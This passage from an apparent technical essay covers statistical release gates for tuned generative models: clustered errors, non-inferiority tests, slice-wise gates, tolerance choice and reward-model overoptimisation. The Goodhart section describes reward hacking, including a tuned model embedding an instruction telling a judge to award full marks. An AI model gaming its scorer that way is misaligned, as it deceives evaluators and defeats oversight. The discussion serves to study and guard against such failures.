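The standard error calculated so far assumes the prompts are independent, but many prompt sets contain families of related prompts, such as one request in ten languages or one template with different nouns. If a candidate has become worse at drawing glass, it will probably lose on all four prompts about wine glasses, and the developer learns less from those four results than from four unrelated ones.

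Clustered standard errors allow for this. They add the products of the deviations for every pair of prompts in the same family. For paired differences, Miller gives

$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \sum_i \sum_j (d_{i,c} - \bar d)(d_{j,c} - \bar d)}$

where $c$ runs over the families and $i$ and $j$ over the prompts in each. If the differences within a family are unrelated, the extra products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each family counts as one observation.

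Suppose the 400 prompts form 100 families of four, and differences in the same family have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the mean grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the standard error rises from 0.38 to 0.52. The interval now runs from −1.93 to 0.13, which includes zero, so the evidence for a regression is no longer clear.

For single models, Miller reports that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H. Clustering can matter less for paired differences, because subtraction removes the difficulty that a family shares. But if tuning has damaged a skill, the damage will still affect the whole family.

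### The bootstrap, and win rates with ties

The paired bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling. A program draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt keeps both of its scores. The program records the mean difference between the scores, repeats the draw perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. If some prompts are related, the program should draw whole families of related prompts instead of individual prompts.

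For a plain average over many prompts, the bootstrap interval is nearly the same as $\bar d \pm 1.96 \times SE$, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary there. It is more useful for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the difference between two medians.

In *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?*, Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small network that adjusts the starting noise improves a text-to-video model. For each of 100 prompts, they generated videos with and without the network from the same five seeds, averaged the scores for each condition and took the difference. Their main measure of motion rose by an average of 0.0018, with a bootstrap interval from −0.0007 to 0.0042. They also ran a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences. About 17% of the time, this gave a mean at least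 as far from zero as the observed one, so they did not claim an improvement.

In the same experiment, the imaging quality score fell from 0.715 to 0.708 and the aesthetic score from 0.638 to 0.635. Jing and colleagues give no intervals for these two scores, which are the ones where someone checking for regressions most needs them.

When a judge picks a winner instead of giving marks, the paired difference on a prompt can be +1 if the candidate wins, 0 if it ties and −1 if it loses. Suppose the candidate wins 150 of the 400 comparisons, loses 190 and ties 60. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is 45%, with an interval from about 40.5% to 49.5%. If it had won 30, lost 70 and tied 300, the win rate would also be 45%, but the interval would be narrower, from 42.6% to 47.4%. Leaving out the ties would turn the second result into a win rate of 30%, which is correct for the prompts where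 the judge had a preference but makes the candidate look far worse overall, so it is best to report all three counts.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the cases where the two models differ. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes the test and switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 such cases. For the wins and losses in the first set of results above, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

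### Small sets of prompts

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. With few scores, the approximation can be poor. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulates tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong questions with a known true accuracy, and counts how often each kind of interval contains it. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The bootstrap also did badly. In the paired comparisons on small sets, every method tested except the Bayesian ones produced intervals that contained the true value much less often than they should.

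The failure is clearest when a candidate wins or loses every comparison. If it wins all 20 in a slice, the usual formula gives a win rate of 100% with an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, which in this case runs from about 84% to 100%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, calculated by assuming that every possible accuracy is equally likely and then updating on the results.

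The simulations use binary scores, so the 92.5% doesn't apply directly to an average of marks out of 100. Differences between continuous scores are often closer to a bell curve, but a few very bad images can still distort the average. The estimate of the standard deviation is also uncertain on a small set, which is usually handled by using a slightly larger multiplier from Student's t distribution.

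The interval is wider for a small slice of the prompts. If only 20 of the 400 prompts are portraits, the standard error for portraits is 1.70 and the multiplier is 2.09, so the interval extends about 3.6 points either way. Portraits could have got worse by three points on average, more than three times the overall fall, and the interval would still include zero.

### More than two models

Comparing more models makes it more likely that a chance difference will look real. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to comparisons of several models. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect for the model, an effect for the question and a random remainder. It then uses a single test for any difference among the models. With two models, this test gives the same result as the paired test.

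He simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. When he tested all six pairs at the 5% level, at least one pair looked different in 19% of the simulations. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests, that share fell to 4%. He then compared six real language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

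In the 400-prompt example, a developer with five candidates would make five comparisons with the incumbent. The Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.58, which widens the interval to between −1.88 and 0.08. The correction reduces false alarms but makes a real regression harder to establish.

Chandrahas applied a similar correction to published scores for nine language models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and he used Holm's method, a less strict refinement of Bonferroni, across all of them. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points.

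By the ordinary formula, each of the three gaps would pass an unpaired test at the 5% level, but the correction raises all three p-values to 0.065. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, so he could not pair the answers. He points out that pairing would probably make the test more sensitive, so three is an upper bound on the number of gaps that are not significant. With the individual answers, all eight gaps might be significant. The reanalysis is a good argument for publishing scores prompt by prompt, but weaker evidence that the ranking was noise.

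### Scorer bias and repeated training

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which prompts were sampled, but not for errors that the guard scorer makes every time. If the scorer gives higher scores to oversaturated colours, adding prompts will only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The two judges' win rates for one of Ban and colleagues' candidates differed by nine percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error is about three points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the judges were probably rewarding different things.

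The interval also treats the candidate as fixed. Tuning the incumbent again with a new random seed would produce a somewhat different candidate, perhaps with a different loss of quality. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model and changed only the seed. The sampling error on its 1,000-question test was ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

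The variation between training runs is sometimes small. *NoiseRater* (2026) repeated the last stage of training an image model, starting from the same checkpoint each time, and measured FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.13, around a tenth of the gains being tested. Tuned candidates also share a starting point, but reinforcement learning may be less stable than the ordinary training in that experiment. A developer who can't do several runs could look at how much the score varies between neighbouring checkpoints, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) found to be a low-compute substitute for repeating the training of language models.

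The interval over prompts is the right one for a developer who is about to release a particular candidate, but a claim about a tuning method requires repeated training runs. Liu and colleagues had only one run per setting, so intervals over the DrawBench prompts could show that those particular models differed in quality, but not how reliably the KL penalty would prevent damage in new runs.

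## The case for a pass rule with a preset tolerance

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about a drop in quality, but developers still need a rule for deciding whether to release the candidate. A common informal rule is to release it if the check finds no statistically significant drop. However, this rule is easier to satisfy with a test that is worse at detecting drops.

In the 400-prompt example, the candidate scored 0.9 points below the incumbent with a standard error of 0.38. That drop is significant, so the candidate fails the informal rule. If the developer had used only 100 prompts and found the same average drop, the standard error would have been 0.76 and the 95% interval would have run from −2.39 to 0.59. That interval includes zero, so the candidate would have passed. A noisier guard scorer would have the same effect, so under the informal rule a developer who tests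 carelessly has a better chance of a pass than one who tests well.

An interval that includes zero may also include large losses. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), which studies software tests written by language models, had no preset margin for one of its experiments, so it reports intervals that include zero as showing no detectable effect, "not equivalence".

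### Three rules applied to the same result

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) distinguishes three release rules. Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $z$ is the multiplier that sets the confidence level.

- Point estimate: release if $\bar d \ge -\varepsilon$
- No detected harm: release if $\bar d + z \times SE \ge -\varepsilon$
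- Non-inferiority: release if $\bar d - z \times SE \ge -\varepsilon$

The informal rule is the no-detected-harm rule with a tolerance of zero. The non-inferiority rule differs from the no-detected-harm rule only in the sign of the standard error term, so a larger standard error makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder.

For a one-sided 95% bound, $z$ is 1.645 instead of 1.96, because the whole 5% risk of error lies on one side. In the example, $1.645 \times 0.38$ is 0.62, so the lower bound is −1.52 and the upper bound is −0.28.

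| Tolerance | Point estimate (−0.90) | No detected harm (−0.28) | Non-inferiority (−1.52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.5 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

With a tolerance of 2 points, the candidate passes the non-inferiority test even though its drop is statistically distinguishable from zero, because the test compares the drop with the tolerance. The candidate is probably worse than the incumbent, but probably by less than 2 points.

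A developer might accept such a loss because the candidate spells much better. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a similar reason for using non-inferiority tests on predictive models, where the candidate may be simpler or cheaper to run. It also extends the test to clustered data. If the 400 prompts form families of four, as in the earlier example, the standard error is 0.52 and the lower bound falls to −1.76. The candidate still passes with a tolerance of 2 and fails with a tolerance of 1.

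The rules differ most when a candidate is harmful and the test is small. Suppose the candidate is truly 2 points worse, the tolerance is 1 point, and the standard deviation is known. The chances of releasing it under each rule are as follows.

| Prompts | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.15% |
| 400 | 16% | Under 0.01% |

### How many prompts the test needs

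A small non-inferiority test is safe, but it rejects good candidates. The test's power is the probability that a candidate passes, given its true difference from the incumbent. Developers often aim for 80% power when the true difference is zero.

The candidate passes if $\bar d$ is at least $-\varepsilon + 1.645 \times SE$. If the true difference is zero, $\bar d$ exceeds a threshold 80% of the time when that threshold lies 0.842 standard errors below zero. The tolerance must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Since $SE = s_d/\sqrt{n}$, the required number of prompts is

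$n = 2.487^2 \times s_d^2/\varepsilon^2$

In the example, $s_d^2$ is 57.6, so a tolerance of 1 requires about 357 prompts. Without pairing, the variance is 288 and each model needs about 1,782 prompts. The 400 prompts were enough for a fair test, because a candidate with no true loss would have passed 84% of the time.

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of prompts needed, to about 1,425 for a tolerance of 0.5. If the candidate is truly worse, the tolerance minus the true drop in quality replaces $\varepsilon$ in the formula. At a tolerance of 1, a candidate that is truly 0.5 points worse also needs about 1,425 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, and one that is 0.9 points worse needs about 36,000.

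Some researchers require stronger evidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, tests non-inferiority at a one-sided level of 2.5%, which is equivalent to using the ordinary two-sided 95% interval. In the example, this raises the multiplier to 1.96 and the number of prompts needed from 357 to about 453.

### Requiring every slice to pass

When scores are averaged, small gains on other slices can mask a large loss on portraits. Zhang, Wu and Qian therefore give each slice its own tolerance and release the candidate only if it passes a non-inferiority test on every slice. Otherwise, the developer keeps the current model.

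Unlike a comparison of many models, this rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because a candidate must pass on every slice. Suppose a candidate's quality on portraits has dropped by more than the tolerance. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the portrait test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of being released. Adding tests on landscapes and street scenes can't raise that chance, even if results on different slices are correlated. A correction would be necessary if passing any one slice were enough, because each slice would then offer another chance of a lucky pass.

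Zhang, Wu and Qian compared the rules in a simulation with 1, 8 or 32 slices and 512 observations per slice. Each paired difference was either −0.2 or +0.2, and the tolerance was 0.02. In the harmful case, one slice had a true average loss of 0.022 and any others had improved by 0.08. The table gives the share of 20,000 trials in which each rule released the harmful model.

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
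|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority, exact test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more slices because it includes a Bonferroni correction. The correction limits false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of harm on each slice, so real harm is more likely to go undetected.

The 99.7% comes from a mild case, in which the true loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.002 and releasing the model would probably do little harm. But the rule also does badly with larger losses. By a normal approximation, with 32 slices it would release a model about three times in four even if the model had lost 0.04 on one slice, which is twice the tolerance.

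The non-inferiority rule needs no correction for multiple slices, but extra slices reduce its power. When every slice had truly improved by 0.01, the candidate passed the exact test 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. A Bonferroni correction lowered the pass rates for eight and 32 slices to 16% and zero. With 2,048 observations per slice, the candidate passed the uncorrected test in every trial, even with 32 slices.

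The 5% limit applies to the chance that a harmful candidate passes, not to the share of released candidates that are harmful. Suppose a team tests 100 candidates, of which 90 are harmful, just beyond the tolerance, and 10 are good. With 80% power, about 4.5 of the harmful candidates and 8 of the good ones would pass, so over a third of the released models would be harmful. The limit also holds only if the developer chose the candidate using data other than the test prompts.

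### When nothing can pass

Zhang, Wu and Qian also tried their procedure on real models, small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They treated each of the ten digits as a slice with a tolerance of 3 percentage points. After the initial training, they continued training on the digits 0 to 4 alone, which reduced overall accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then blended the weights of the old and new networks to find a better candidate. The blends recovered all the lost accuracy, averaging 94.9% or 94.8% depending on the method, but the test rejected the proposed blend in all five runs.

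In a second experiment, training continued on all ten digits. Accuracy rose to 95.9% for the new network and to 95.7% and 95.4% for the two kinds of blend. The test again rejected every proposal, so the incumbent stayed in place in all ten runs.

We can learn little about the candidates from these failures, because none could have passed. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples, and the test used Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each difference lies within a known range. With 36 examples, the lower bound is 41 percentage points below the observed difference. To pass, a candidate would have to improve by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already over 90% accurate. Reducing this margin to 3 points would take about 6,658 examples per digit.

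The choice of bound accounts for much of this drawback. For the 400 image prompts, Hoeffding's inequality allows for paired differences anywhere from −100 to +100, so its margin of error is 12.2 points. The normal approximation uses the observed spread, which gives a margin of 0.62 points but only an approximate guarantee. With a few hundred prompts, however, a developer could never release anything under the Hoeffding test. Zhang, Wu and Qian acknowledge that less conservative tests might help. Developers can calculate a test's power before they generate any images, and so avoid running a check that no candidate could pass.

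### Guardrail metrics in A/B tests

Technology companies face a similar decision when they run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule used at Spotify. A success metric, such as minutes of music played, is one the change should improve. A guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, is one the change shouldn't worsen by more than a set margin. In model tuning, the narrow metric corresponds to the success metric and the guard scorer to the guardrail metric.

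Under their basic rule, a change ships only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. The success metrics share the 5% error rate because any one of them can justify shipping. The guardrails need no such correction because all of them must pass, as with Zhang, Wu and Qian's slices.

However, the guardrails do need a correction for power. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, the chance that all ten pass is $0.8^{10}$, or under 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the permitted 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good change among the ten guardrails and the success criterion, so each needs 98.2% power. With the numbers from the image example, this raises the requirement from 357 prompts to about 805. Fewer prompts would be enough if the guard scores were positively correlated,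 but the developer may not know the correlation in advance.

In simulations with five success metrics and five independent guardrails, a good change passed the complete Spotify rule 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them. A developer who adds several guard scorers should expect a similar loss of power unless the test sample also grows. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters sometimes leave out a guardrail because it would need too large a sample, then use it in the decision anyway, without controlling its error rate.

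The complete rule also blocks a change if any metric gets significantly worse, even if the loss is within the tolerance. It would therefore reject the image candidate at a tolerance of 2. This condition is meant to protect against unnecessarily large tolerances. With a standard deviation like the example's, testing a tolerance of 2 takes only about 90 prompts, so 400 are enough to reveal a loss that the tolerance was meant to permit.

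This extra condition is useful as a warning but questionable as a reason to reject a candidate. With 40,000 prompts, the standard error would be 0.04, so a drop of 0.1 points would be significant. A developer who had decided to accept a drop of 1 point would then reject a candidate for a tenth of that, only because the test was large. It seems better to treat a significant drop within the tolerance as a reason to look at the images before release.

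### A Bayesian release gate

A Bayesian rule replaces the confidence bound with a probability that the candidate is too much worse. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe one for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The program calculates

$\rho = P(p_B < p_A - \delta)$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true pass rates of the old and new systems and $\delta$ is the smallest loss that matters, by default 3 percentage points. It blocks the new system if $\rho$ is at least 0.8 and promotes it if $\rho$ is below 0.5, or below 0.4 in a stricter setting. Anything in between goes to a person for review. A separate category, "not evaluable", prevents missing scores from being treated as passes.

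A probability of harm is easier to explain to a manager than a confidence bound, and the review category is useful, but the thresholds are lenient. In the image example, if every true difference was equally plausible beforehand, the candidate has a 39.6% probability of having lost more than 1 point, and even the stricter setting would promote it. Under the same assumption, the non-inferiority test passes a candidate only when that probability is at most 5%.

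Zeloni and colleagues simulated a new system that was truly 5 points worse, using 20 to 200 test cases. A naive rule based on the point estimate promoted it 29% to 42% of the time, and the stricter Bayesian setting still did so 22% to 35% of the time. The default setting promoted it 30% to 44% of the time, which was sometimes no better than the naive rule.

But with so few cases, a 5% limit would often block an unchanged system. With 200 cases per system and the simulation's pass rates, a non-inferiority test would promote the worse system only about 1% of the time, but an unchanged system only about 22% of the time. The stricter Bayesian setting promoted the unchanged system 76% of the time. A company that can have people review doubtful cases might reasonably prefer that balance.

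Zeloni and colleagues also treat the two runs as independent, although both systems answer the same questions. This overstates the uncertainty and so moves $\rho$ towards 0.5 from either side. They call the assumption conservative, but it is only partly so, because it can keep a bad system from reaching the 0.8 needed for a block as well as send a good one to review.

### Choosing the tolerance

All these rules depend on a tolerance that statistics can't supply. A tolerance of 1 point means little unless someone knows how a 1-point loss looks to people, and statistical significance doesn't provide that knowledge. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) compared automatic metrics with human ratings of generated text. BERTScore scores, which measure similarity to a reference text, differed significantly in over half of the system pairs where the human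 ratings did not.

One approach is to start from a human preference rate and work back to a score. Developers can show people pairs of images with known scores, ask which they prefer, and fit the curve

$P(\text{candidate preferred}) = 1/(1 + e^{-kd})$

where $d$ is the difference in score and $k$ is the strength of the relationship. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable scale. If $k$ turned out to be 0.1 for the 100-point guard scorer, a loss of 2 points would correspond to a win rate of 45% and a loss of 1 point to 47.5%. A developer willing to accept a 45% win rate in return for better spelling would then choose a tolerance of 2.

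*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar conversion for training, including for an aesthetic score from 1 to 10. If $k$ is set to 1 on such a scale, a one-point lead corresponds to winning 73% of votes, a figure that can be checked only against actual votes.

The conversion is also rough for averages. An average loss of 2 points could mean that every image is 2 points worse, or that one image in 20 is 40 points worse and the rest are unchanged. With $k = 0.1$, the win rate would be 45% in the first case and about 48% in the second, although many users would mind the second more. A limit on the share of very bad images would guard against the second case better than a smaller tolerance on the average.

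Machine translation has the best data on what score differences mean. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) used human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems to find how often a metric and people ranked a pair the same way. The table gives the score difference needed for each level of agreement with people on two metrics, BLEU and CometKiwi. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and CometKiwi is a trained model that needs no reference.

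| Metric | 60% agreement | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | Never reached |
| CometKiwi | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

A developer who wants to ignore losses so small that people would confirm them only 60% of the time might set a tolerance of 0.16 on CometKiwi. The 60% measures how often people agree that one system is better, not how much better they think it is. Score differences have the advantage of staying fairly stable as the test set grows. When Kocmi and colleagues enlarged a test set, the score difference stayed about the same while the p-value kept falling.

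The calibration data has to come from models like those in the check. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched human rankings about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time for unrelated systems. A candidate and its incumbent are closely related, which helps, but tuning on a narrow metric may cause unusual kinds of damage. In the FLUX.1-dev experiment by Wang and colleagues, people much preferred the untuned model to a checkpoint whose guard scores had hardly changed. Human votes on earlier tuned models, including bad ones, would be the best data for setting the tolerance.

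Another approach comes from drug trials, where a new drug may have to preserve a set fraction of an existing drug's benefit. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, apply this to image models that learn from their own scores. The comparison model had an external judge for every training image, while their method used external scorers for only a small fraction. They set the margin at half the gap between the comparison model and a model trained with no external scores. These models scored 56.0 and 44.9 on GenEval, so the margin was 5.55 points.

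This margin is generous because training had damaged the model without external scores. On DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, the comparison model scored 79.0 and the margin was 2.25, so a method with a true score of 76.8 would be within the margin despite being slightly worse than the untuned model, which scored 76.9. Chen and Pan's full method scored above the comparison model at the coverage levels they highlight, so the generous margin did not affect their main conclusion. For a regression check, however, the incumbent's own score is a better starting point than a damaged model's.

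Their rule also sets a minimum margin of two standard errors of the untuned model's score. This minimum never applied in their experiments, but it would bring back the original problem, because a smaller or noisier benchmark has a larger standard error and would get a larger tolerance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a better approach, in which researchers base the margin on the smallest difference of practical interest before seeing the data. It also notes that its own 2-point margin is the smallest its paired comparisons could show. If the smallest difference that matters is below what the test can show, the test needs more data.

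Fixing the tolerance in advance matters most when results are close. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for how much accuracy a language model could lose when another model challenged its answers. The trained model's interval ran from −1.5 to +6.1 points and the base model's from −28.8 to −13.5, so a tolerance of 3 or 10 would have given the same verdicts. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which tests compressed programming models, had closer results. Two of its adjusted p-values were 0.051, and the verdicts it reached with a tolerance of 3 points hold only between 2.6 and 3.1, so anyone choosing the tolerance afterwards could have changed them.

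### What to do with an inconclusive result

A candidate that fails a non-inferiority test may still be acceptable. If the upper bound is also below minus the tolerance, the loss is probably too large. If the bounds lie on either side of minus the tolerance, the result is inconclusive, as it is for the image candidate at a tolerance of 1, with bounds of −1.52 and −0.28.

The default should be to keep the incumbent, which is already in use and is the baseline for measuring any loss. Whether to test further depends on why the result was inconclusive. If the average difference was close to zero and the interval was wide, more prompts may well produce a clear result. If the interval was narrow and the average difference was close to the tolerance, as with this candidate, tens of thousands of prompts might not be enough. Trying an earlier checkpoint or a gentler tuning run is then a better use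 of compute, though Zhang, Wu and Qian point out that a repaired candidate needs fresh test data or a valid plan made in advance.

Adding prompts until the candidate passes would give it more chances to pass by luck. A developer who expects to need a second look can plan for it by splitting the 5% error rate, for instance into 2.5% for a test on 400 prompts and 2.5% for a final test on 1,600. The first test then uses a multiplier of 1.96, which makes it slightly harder to pass.

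The plan can also include human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that an automatic metric usually gives a precise but biased estimate of the difference people would report, while human ratings alone are noisy because there are few of them. It combines metric scores for all the outputs with human scores for a small sample. When a candidate's result is inconclusive, adding human ratings could be more informative than adding another thousand guard scores, because they also test whether the guard scorer measures the right thing.

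Small losses in quality can add up across releases even when every candidate passes. If each of five successive releases scores 0.9 points below the one before it and the tolerance is 2 points, all five pass, but the fifth model is 4.5 points below the original. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model or setting a total tolerance for the series.

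## The case for limiting optimisation instead of relying on a second score

Every pass rule assumes that the guard scorer's marks are accurate. On the third view of the check, however, a guard scorer is only another proxy for true quality, like the narrow metric. Heavy tuning produces outputs unlike anything in either scorer's training data, and a second score may add little when judging them. It is then safer to limit how far tuning can change the model, or to repair the reward so that it has fewer flaws to exploit.

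Limiting the total change also restricts every kind of damage, including kinds that nobody thought to measure, whereas a guard scorer can detect only faults that lower its score.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied the scheme to reward models.

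Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose a text score equals the true legibility of a sign plus an independent random error. The highest-scoring signs will then be partly the most legible and partly the luckiest. If $X$ is true quality, $Z$ is the error and both follow bell curves, the expected quality of an output with proxy score $x$ is

$E[X] + (x - E[X] - E[Z]) \times Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))$

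If quality and error vary equally, a sign that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. A guard scorer with unrelated errors would show this smaller gain but no regression, because under these assumptions true quality still rises with the score, though more slowly.

In extremal failure, the proxy works on ordinary outputs but breaks down on unusual ones. Larger letters make a sign easier to read until they cover the whole picture. A reward model may learn from short answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after the extra text stops helping. A guard scorer can reveal this failure if it still works on the unusual outputs. An aesthetic predictor, for example, would probably give a low score to a page of giant letters. Gao and colleagues think extremal failure is the main reason true quality eventually falls in their experiments, which is encouraging for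 anyone relying on a guard scorer.

Causal failure occurs when a metric rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the tuned model then writes longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, if good photographers often blur the background, a preference model may reward blur. A guard scorer helps only if it doesn't rely on the same feature. Two preference models trained on votes for similar pictures might both reward blur, so adding blur would raise both scores.

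In adversarial failure, the tuned model actively manipulates the scorer. A language model could add a sentence to its answer telling the judge to award full marks, and an image model could put the same sentence on a wall in the picture. An aesthetic predictor probably wouldn't respond to the instruction, but a second language-model judge might follow it. Gao and colleagues considered the models in their experiments too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of them.

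### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters to avoid collecting human votes at every stage of tuning. They treated the score from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against each small reward model and recorded how the gold score changed.

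They did this in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ selection, where the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Selection changes no weights, but it still shifts the distribution of answers, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats.

With either method, the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's proxy score kept rising. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic (the top answer among 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55), but the averages over many prompts follow smooth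 curves.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ the gain in gold score over the untuned model. The curves are

$R = d(a - bd)$ for best-of-$n$, and

$R = d(a - b\log d)$ for reinforcement learning,

where $a$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first and $b$ how quickly the benefit wears off. Each method has its own fitted values. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so the gold score held up for longer.

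Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is known to have an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small changes.

### Where quality peaks

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero, which is at $d = a/(2b)$. Its height there is $a^2/(4b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$ ($d^2 = 4$ nats), where the gain is 1. Setting $\log n - (n-1)/n$ equal to 4 gives $n \approx 147$.

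This curve is symmetrical about its peak, so the gain at $d = 3$, or 9 nats, has dropped to 0.75, the same as at $d = 1$. Generating about 22,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score therefore gives about the same gain as generating six.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$. It is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$, so the peak is at

$d = e^{a/b - 1}$

and its height is $b$ times that distance. With the same illustrative numbers, $d$ is about 20 and the divergence about 403 nats. Because $a/b$ is in the exponent, small errors in the estimates matter a great deal. If $b$ were 10% larger, the peak would be at 195 nats instead of 403. The same change would move the best-of-$n$ peak only from 4 nats to 3.3. A developer using reinforcement learning could therefore have quite good estimates of both coefficients and still set the limit at twice the right distance.

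The curves also show that overoptimisation can occur without regression. In the best-of-$n$ example, the gain is still 0.75 at 9 nats, so even a perfect guard scorer would rate the output above the incumbent's. The candidate would pass, although one with less optimisation would have been better. Quality returns to the incumbent's level only at $d = a/b = 4$, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt. To find the peak, a developer has to compare candidates with each other as well as with the incumbent.

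### What the gold model shows about guard scorers

In this experiment, the gold score fell while the proxy score was rising, so a developer who watched the gold score would have known when to stop. This shows that a perfect measurement would be useful and that the proxy score can't replace it. But the gold score is correct by definition, because the gold model defines quality in the experiment. The result therefore doesn't show how well a real guard scorer, which can be wrong, would catch overoptimisation.

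Suppose a guard scorer shares some of the proxy's flaws, and these add $0.5d$ to its score. In the best-of-$n$ example, the guard score is then $d(1.5 - 0.25d)$, which peaks at $d = 3$ instead of 2. A developer who stopped at that peak would select from 22,000 answers instead of 147 and lose a quarter of the available gain. The guard score would still eventually fall, so the developer might well conclude that the check had worked.

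Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not transfer to real settings, because reward models can be substantially correlated. All of theirs used the GPT-3 architecture, and the small ones were trained on the gold model's labels. If the gold model shared flaws with the small ones, human raters might have seen quality fall before the gold model's score did. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what people choose when they label answers and what they really want.

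### How much optimisation the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance and that more data helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. For a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

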